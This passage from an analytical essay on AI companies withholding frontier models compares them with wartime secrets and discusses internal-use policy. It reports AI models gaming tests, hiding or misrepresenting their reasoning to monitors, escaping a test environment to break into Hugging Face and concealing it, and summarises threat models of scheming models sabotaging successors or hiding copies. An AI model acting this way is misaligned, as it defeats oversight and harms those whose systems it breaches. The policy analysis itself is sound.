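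Companies tie safety measures to thresholds like this one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

### Results from models outsiders cannot use

A company can withhold a model and still publish what it produces. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model started with about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked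 mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer could check.

The following month, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) in Axios. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

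Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence about a hidden model because anyone with the right training can check them without seeing the model. After October, outsiders knew that OpenAI had a model that could make progress on hundreds of research problems with little guidance. The list of its failures would have been just as informative. A proof does not show when the company first had the model, how much computing the model needed, or how well it does work that is harder to check. A company that wanted to hide how far ahead it was could publish a result months after finding it.

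Accidents can also reveal unreleased models, and companies have less control over this kind of disclosure. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to such models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Publishing the attack on HAWK

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a new way to break a cryptographic system is useful only to some people and dangerous to others. Anthropic found one in the summer of 2026 and published it on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. It attacks HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard intended to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

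Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a signature's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

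An intelligence agency might have kept the attack secret, waited for governments and companies to adopt HAWK, and then forged signatures. It would have gained nothing until then, because nobody was using HAWK yet, and it would have had to hope that nobody else found the flaw in the meantime. Experts had tried for two years without finding it, which suggests that this hope was once reasonable, but it was much less reasonable once a model could find the attack for $100,000. For everyone else, publication was most useful before adoption, when only a proposal had to be replaced.

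In this case, Anthropic was willing to publish a serious attack when publication carried little risk. That is weak evidence of what a company would do with an attack on a widely used cipher, where publication could expose millions of people before they could switch to another. VandeHei's report that leading AI companies had privately warned the NSA about progress on the mathematics behind encryption suggests that they do not treat all such results alike.

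### Models that may stay inside

By late 2026 some employees at the leading companies thought withholding should become permanent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed it was safe to release them. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

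The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on the tests. Developers have also relied on reading the models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

Mills had many sources for one news story but did not name them, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. "Far more powerful" also sounds like a bigger gap than the 5 points Brinton calculated. Both claims can be right, because Brinton's average ends in September and covers only Anthropic, whereas the Axios story appeared on 24 November, after the Riemann proof.

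Keeping a model inside a company does not remove the danger if staff rely on it for important work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But models used internally may lack the protections that customers see. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with senior researchers from both companies. They said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

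*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models may be worse than an early release. The paper reasons that if an internal model used to build its successor has the wrong goals, or serves only a few people, it could pass those goals on to the more powerful model before anyone outside has seen either. Checking the successor just before its release might then be too late, because it could be able to appear safe when it isn't. A long delay also leaves the public and most safety researchers studying outdated models, and concentrates the strongest ones in a few hands.

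The essay's author concedes that holding back the first models that could help someone build a biological weapon would probably reduce the risk in the short term. A public model also helps rival developers, who can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, and the author considers this perhaps the strongest reason for delay. The author tentatively judged that Mythos itself posed little risk of global catastrophe and should have come out soon after training, but wrote before the incidents and results of the autumn.

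In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Brinton and Patel (2026) propose requiring companies to release a model before using it to develop the next one. Some of the people Mills interviewed instead favoured companies keeping their best models to themselves and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics.

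## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Axelrod and Iliev designed their formula for software flaws, and there appear to be no published values of S or P for an AI model, so using it to compare AI with Ultra or the F-117 is an extrapolation. The arguments about how to regulate internal models are better supported, because people who work on the problem have made them publicly.

### Research leaves few traces

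Every convoy that the British steered around the U-boats gave Germany some reason to suspect that its messages were being read. A company that uses a model to write code and run experiments for the next one, however, works on its own computers, and its rivals suffer no losses to explain. The chance that the secret survives use (S) should therefore be close to the chance that it survives unused (P), in which case the owner should use the model constantly under the formula.

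Rivals may still notice that a company's products are improving unusually fast, or that it has published proofs no public model could have found. They may then suspect that the company has a better model internally, but they can't tell how much of its progress depended on that model. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a tentative estimate of how much AI had contributed to the company's progress, and an outsider's estimate would be less reliable.

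The formula also omits the improvement in a capability that comes from using it. This benefit was minor for Ultra, where old decrypts gave Bletchley cribs for new messages, but it can be larger for AI because a model can help to build a better model. Suppose that each year of use multiplies the edge, and everything the owner can gain from it, by g. Using the secret now then brings s + wgSV, and holding it back brings wPV, so the owner should use it whenever s is at least w(P − gS)V. With P at 0.8, S at 0.7 and g at 1.2, gS is 0.84 and this threshold is negative. The owner should then use the model even in a year when it brings no immediate gain, despite the extra risk of exposure.

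Axelrod and Iliev's paper does not include this extension, but the evidence from Anthropic suggests that g is above 1. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the company's acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Break-ins are closer to Ultra

A model that breaks into other people's networks leaves evidence that its victims can find. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Gioino recounts that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag their activity. According to Alan Chan's colleague Sam Manning, the agents had also tried to hide what they had done.

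An intelligence agency would take more care than these agents, which were not carrying out a planned secret operation. But any intrusion could be discovered, so S should be lower than P. The owner then has the same reasons as the Allies had to wait for higher stakes and to arrange cover, for example by imitating the methods of ordinary criminals.

AI has one advantage over Ultra. If Germany had traced a single sinking to decrypts, the Allies might have lost the source on every front. A victim who traces a break-in to a software flaw can repair the flaw, but the model that found it may find another. The model is therefore probably much more likely to survive use than any one flaw is, and its owner can use up flaws fairly freely.

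### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI gives the most specific current estimate of how long rivals need to catch up. It put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap may reach nine months for Chinese developers. The article's headline mentions export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

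*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, gave a very different impression. It put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a small percentage can represent several months of work. The 8-point gap that Epoch AI's estimate is based on, for example, is only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150.

If a lead lasts four months on average, and the chance of losing it is the same every month, it has about a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. If the average is nine months, the chance is 24 percent. Even then, an owner who rolled the ordinary die once a year should use the secret on every roll, even when using it is certain to expose it. An owner who faced new stakes every month could reasonably pass up the least valuable occasions, but could not reasonably wait years for a great one, as the Air Force did with the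 F-117.

A rival that matches a developer's public model has not necessarily caught up, because the developer may already have a better one. Anthropic's internal models were roughly two and a half to four months ahead of its public ones. If the makers of open-weight models have no better unreleased models, Anthropic's internal models would be about six and a half to eight months ahead of theirs. A developer can keep its lead for as long as it keeps improving its models, even though each one is useful as a secret only for a short time.

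The length of the lead also depends on what the leader lets others use. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It focuses on distillation because this probably has a large effect and is relatively fixable. If this is right, a developer endangers its lead mainly by selling access to its model, whereas the Allies endangered theirs by acting on the messages they decrypted.

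### What a developer gives up

Admiral Pound wanted to leave the U-boat tankers alone to protect Ultra. Anthropic also limited the use of a capability when it restricted Mythos, but the parallel is inexact because the company had announced the model and gave the danger of misuse as its reason. A company that withheld a model to stop rivals from copying it would be a closer match.

Whatever the motive, the losses differ from Ultra's, being mainly revenue, public benefit and defensive work left undone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. As chief executive, he has an incentive to say so, but keeping Mythos from most customers for 15 weeks must have lost Anthropic some sales.

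Lost revenue is possible to estimate, but the public's losses are harder to count, just as historians struggle to count the attacks that Allied commanders did not make. For example, nobody will know which software flaw a hospital would have repaired if it had received the model in April. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that the public could use better models to reason and coordinate. Its author thinks that a limited release, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public one.

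The essay also considers the opposite strategy of deliberately keeping the gap wide, so that selected defenders always have much better models than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and take great discipline, and society would be unprepared for any sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public.

### Companies cannot enforce silence

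Britain could prosecute codebreakers who talked, and the US Air Force gave F-117 pilots regular lie-detector tests. A company can restrict access to a model and fire or sue people who talk about it, but its staff can resign and go to the press. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that when an Anthropic researcher quit in September over fears about AI safety, the news went to the top of the Wall Street Journal's website and dozens of politicians called for new rules.

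AI companies also recruit from the same group of people. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He presents this as a way to spread good safety practices, but people who move between companies can take other knowledge with them.

Complete silence also costs a company money, because it gains when investors and customers believe that it is ahead. The Allies did not need to impress anyone with Ultra. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

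These limits on secrecy could weaken. A company that works for an intelligence agency comes under the state's secrecy laws, although the press still learned of the NSA's use of Mythos. If models take over more of the research, fewer employees will know enough to raise an alarm. A company can also monitor everything a model does and erase its memory afterwards, while wartime governments could do neither with their clerks.

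### What hidden research could conceal

The Allies restrained themselves partly out of self-interest, since they could have lost their source by attacking carelessly. A developer whose research leaves no trace lacks that motive. The formula includes only the owner's gains, so constant use of a model would be the best choice under it even if that endangered everyone else. Any restraint has to come from the developer's conscience, its fear of losing control of the model, or outside rules.

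*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes two dangers of unsupervised internal use, one of which is loss of control. A company uses a model to help build a better one, uses the better model as a researcher, and repeats the process. Each round may go faster and be harder for people to follow. The danger is greatest if a model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave normally. It could tamper with the training of its successors or hide copies of itself before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

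The other danger is that a company could improve its models very quickly in private and gain enormous economic and political power before governments noticed, even if no model misbehaved. If the company also had no internal checks, a small group or even one person might use the models to seize power from a government.

The argument was largely theoretical in 2025. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues suggested that companies might run internal models with incomplete safeguards, but conceded that there was no public evidence either way. Gioino has since reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems. These incidents support the claim about weak safeguards, but they do not show a model corrupting its successor, and the concentration of power is still a forecast.

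*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies test for scheming before using a model internally, limit who can use it, and set up bodies to oversee its use. It also recommends that they work with governments to plan for emergencies and tell selected agencies what their internal models can do. This last proposal resembles Harold Brown's attempt in 1980 to admit that stealth existed while protecting the technical details, except that the audience would be much smaller.

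The primer's review of more than twenty American and European legal texts found that the word "deploy" could often cover internal use. But in practice, some rules apply mainly at release. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. Its author worries that such rules delay public access while internal use continues, which widens the gap between the two.

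### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period.

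Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay freed staff for security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues.

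Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these waits would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
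|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same method, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost absurdly small. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 50 percent faster than the last, each wait delays progress by less than five days, and all six delay it by 28 days.

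A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. Research that rivals can't detect would be hidden from a regulator too, so a company could break the rule unnoticed. The waiting period would therefore depend on Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee.

Delay also shrinks the lead over foreign rivals. If only American companies waited, a two-month delay would use up half of a four-month lead, though rivals who depend on American models would slow down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than any American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

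### Patel's amendment

On 2 December, Patel proposed changing the waiting period so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton had made a similar proposal a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, but without a waiting period.

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it should not trust it to build a more powerful one. Public use would expose faults, show governments what was coming, and make it harder for one company to pull far ahead in secret. Otherwise, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A release requires safeguards, product design and legal work that don't help build the next model, and releases may become unpopular once AI begins to replace whole jobs. A company may also expect to earn far more by reaching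 superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

The first argument for withholding a model is that the public could misuse it. Millions of people can try to trick a public model into helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, whereas a company knows who its employees are. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release but safe enough for supervised research. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user building a weapon would also miss a group of models sabotaging the training of their successors. This reply is convincing when the same monitoring has to prevent both dangers, but less so when the danger is that one user in a million finds a way around the safeguards.

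The risk of theft is a weaker reason for secrecy. Discovering Ultra would not have given Germany Bletchley's bombes, but a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gets the capability itself. METR concedes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, but it lists theft among the dangers of unreleased models, since weights can be stolen before a model is released. Customers normally use a model on the company's computers and never receive the weights, so stronger security is a better remedy than secrecy.

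The hardest objection to answer is that rivals could copy a model during the 90 days. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research. This would stop rivals from using them as researchers, but not from training their own models on the answers to other questions. The public would also be testing a version that did not do the work Patel most fears. In his example, releasing Fable would be enough to permit internal research with Mythos.

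The amendment therefore addresses secret concentrations of power better than it addresses hidden faults in how a model does research, which evaluators inside the company are more likely to find. The amendment would also, perhaps unintentionally, give governments considerable power over AI companies, since an order like the June directive against Fable could then stop a company's research as well as its sales.

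### Two famous successes are a poor sample

Ultra and the F-117 are well known because they stayed secret for years, seemed important, and eventually became public. Historians would be much less likely to write about a capability that the enemy discovered within a month, and they cannot write about one that is still secret.

The missing failures make secrets look safer than they are. If S were 0.5 a year, only about 3 secrets in 100 would survive five years of use. A historian who studied just those three would find fifteen combined years of use without an exposure. The sample also lacks secrets that never came out, which biases it in the opposite direction because the longest-lived secrets are among them. Nobody can say which bias is larger without knowing how many secrets never came out.

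Four less successful secrets from the same period were lost or weakened, only one of them because of how it was used. Poland could no longer read most Enigma messages after Germany introduced new rotors. The Americans lost the ability to read a Japanese attachés' code because another American agency searched embassy offices in Portugal, and they later lost much of their advantage in tracking Soviet submarines because of a spy ring. Germany lost its access to Allied convoy messages after U-boat Command used them too openly. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a cautious owner can easily lose a secret for reasons unrelated to how it is used.

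Ultra is effectively the only example here of fighting with a hidden capability, since the F-117 has no known combat missions from its secret years. The record of AI models has similar gaps. Mythos is known because Anthropic exposed some documents and then announced the model. A model that a company had secretly used for a year would be missing from the record.
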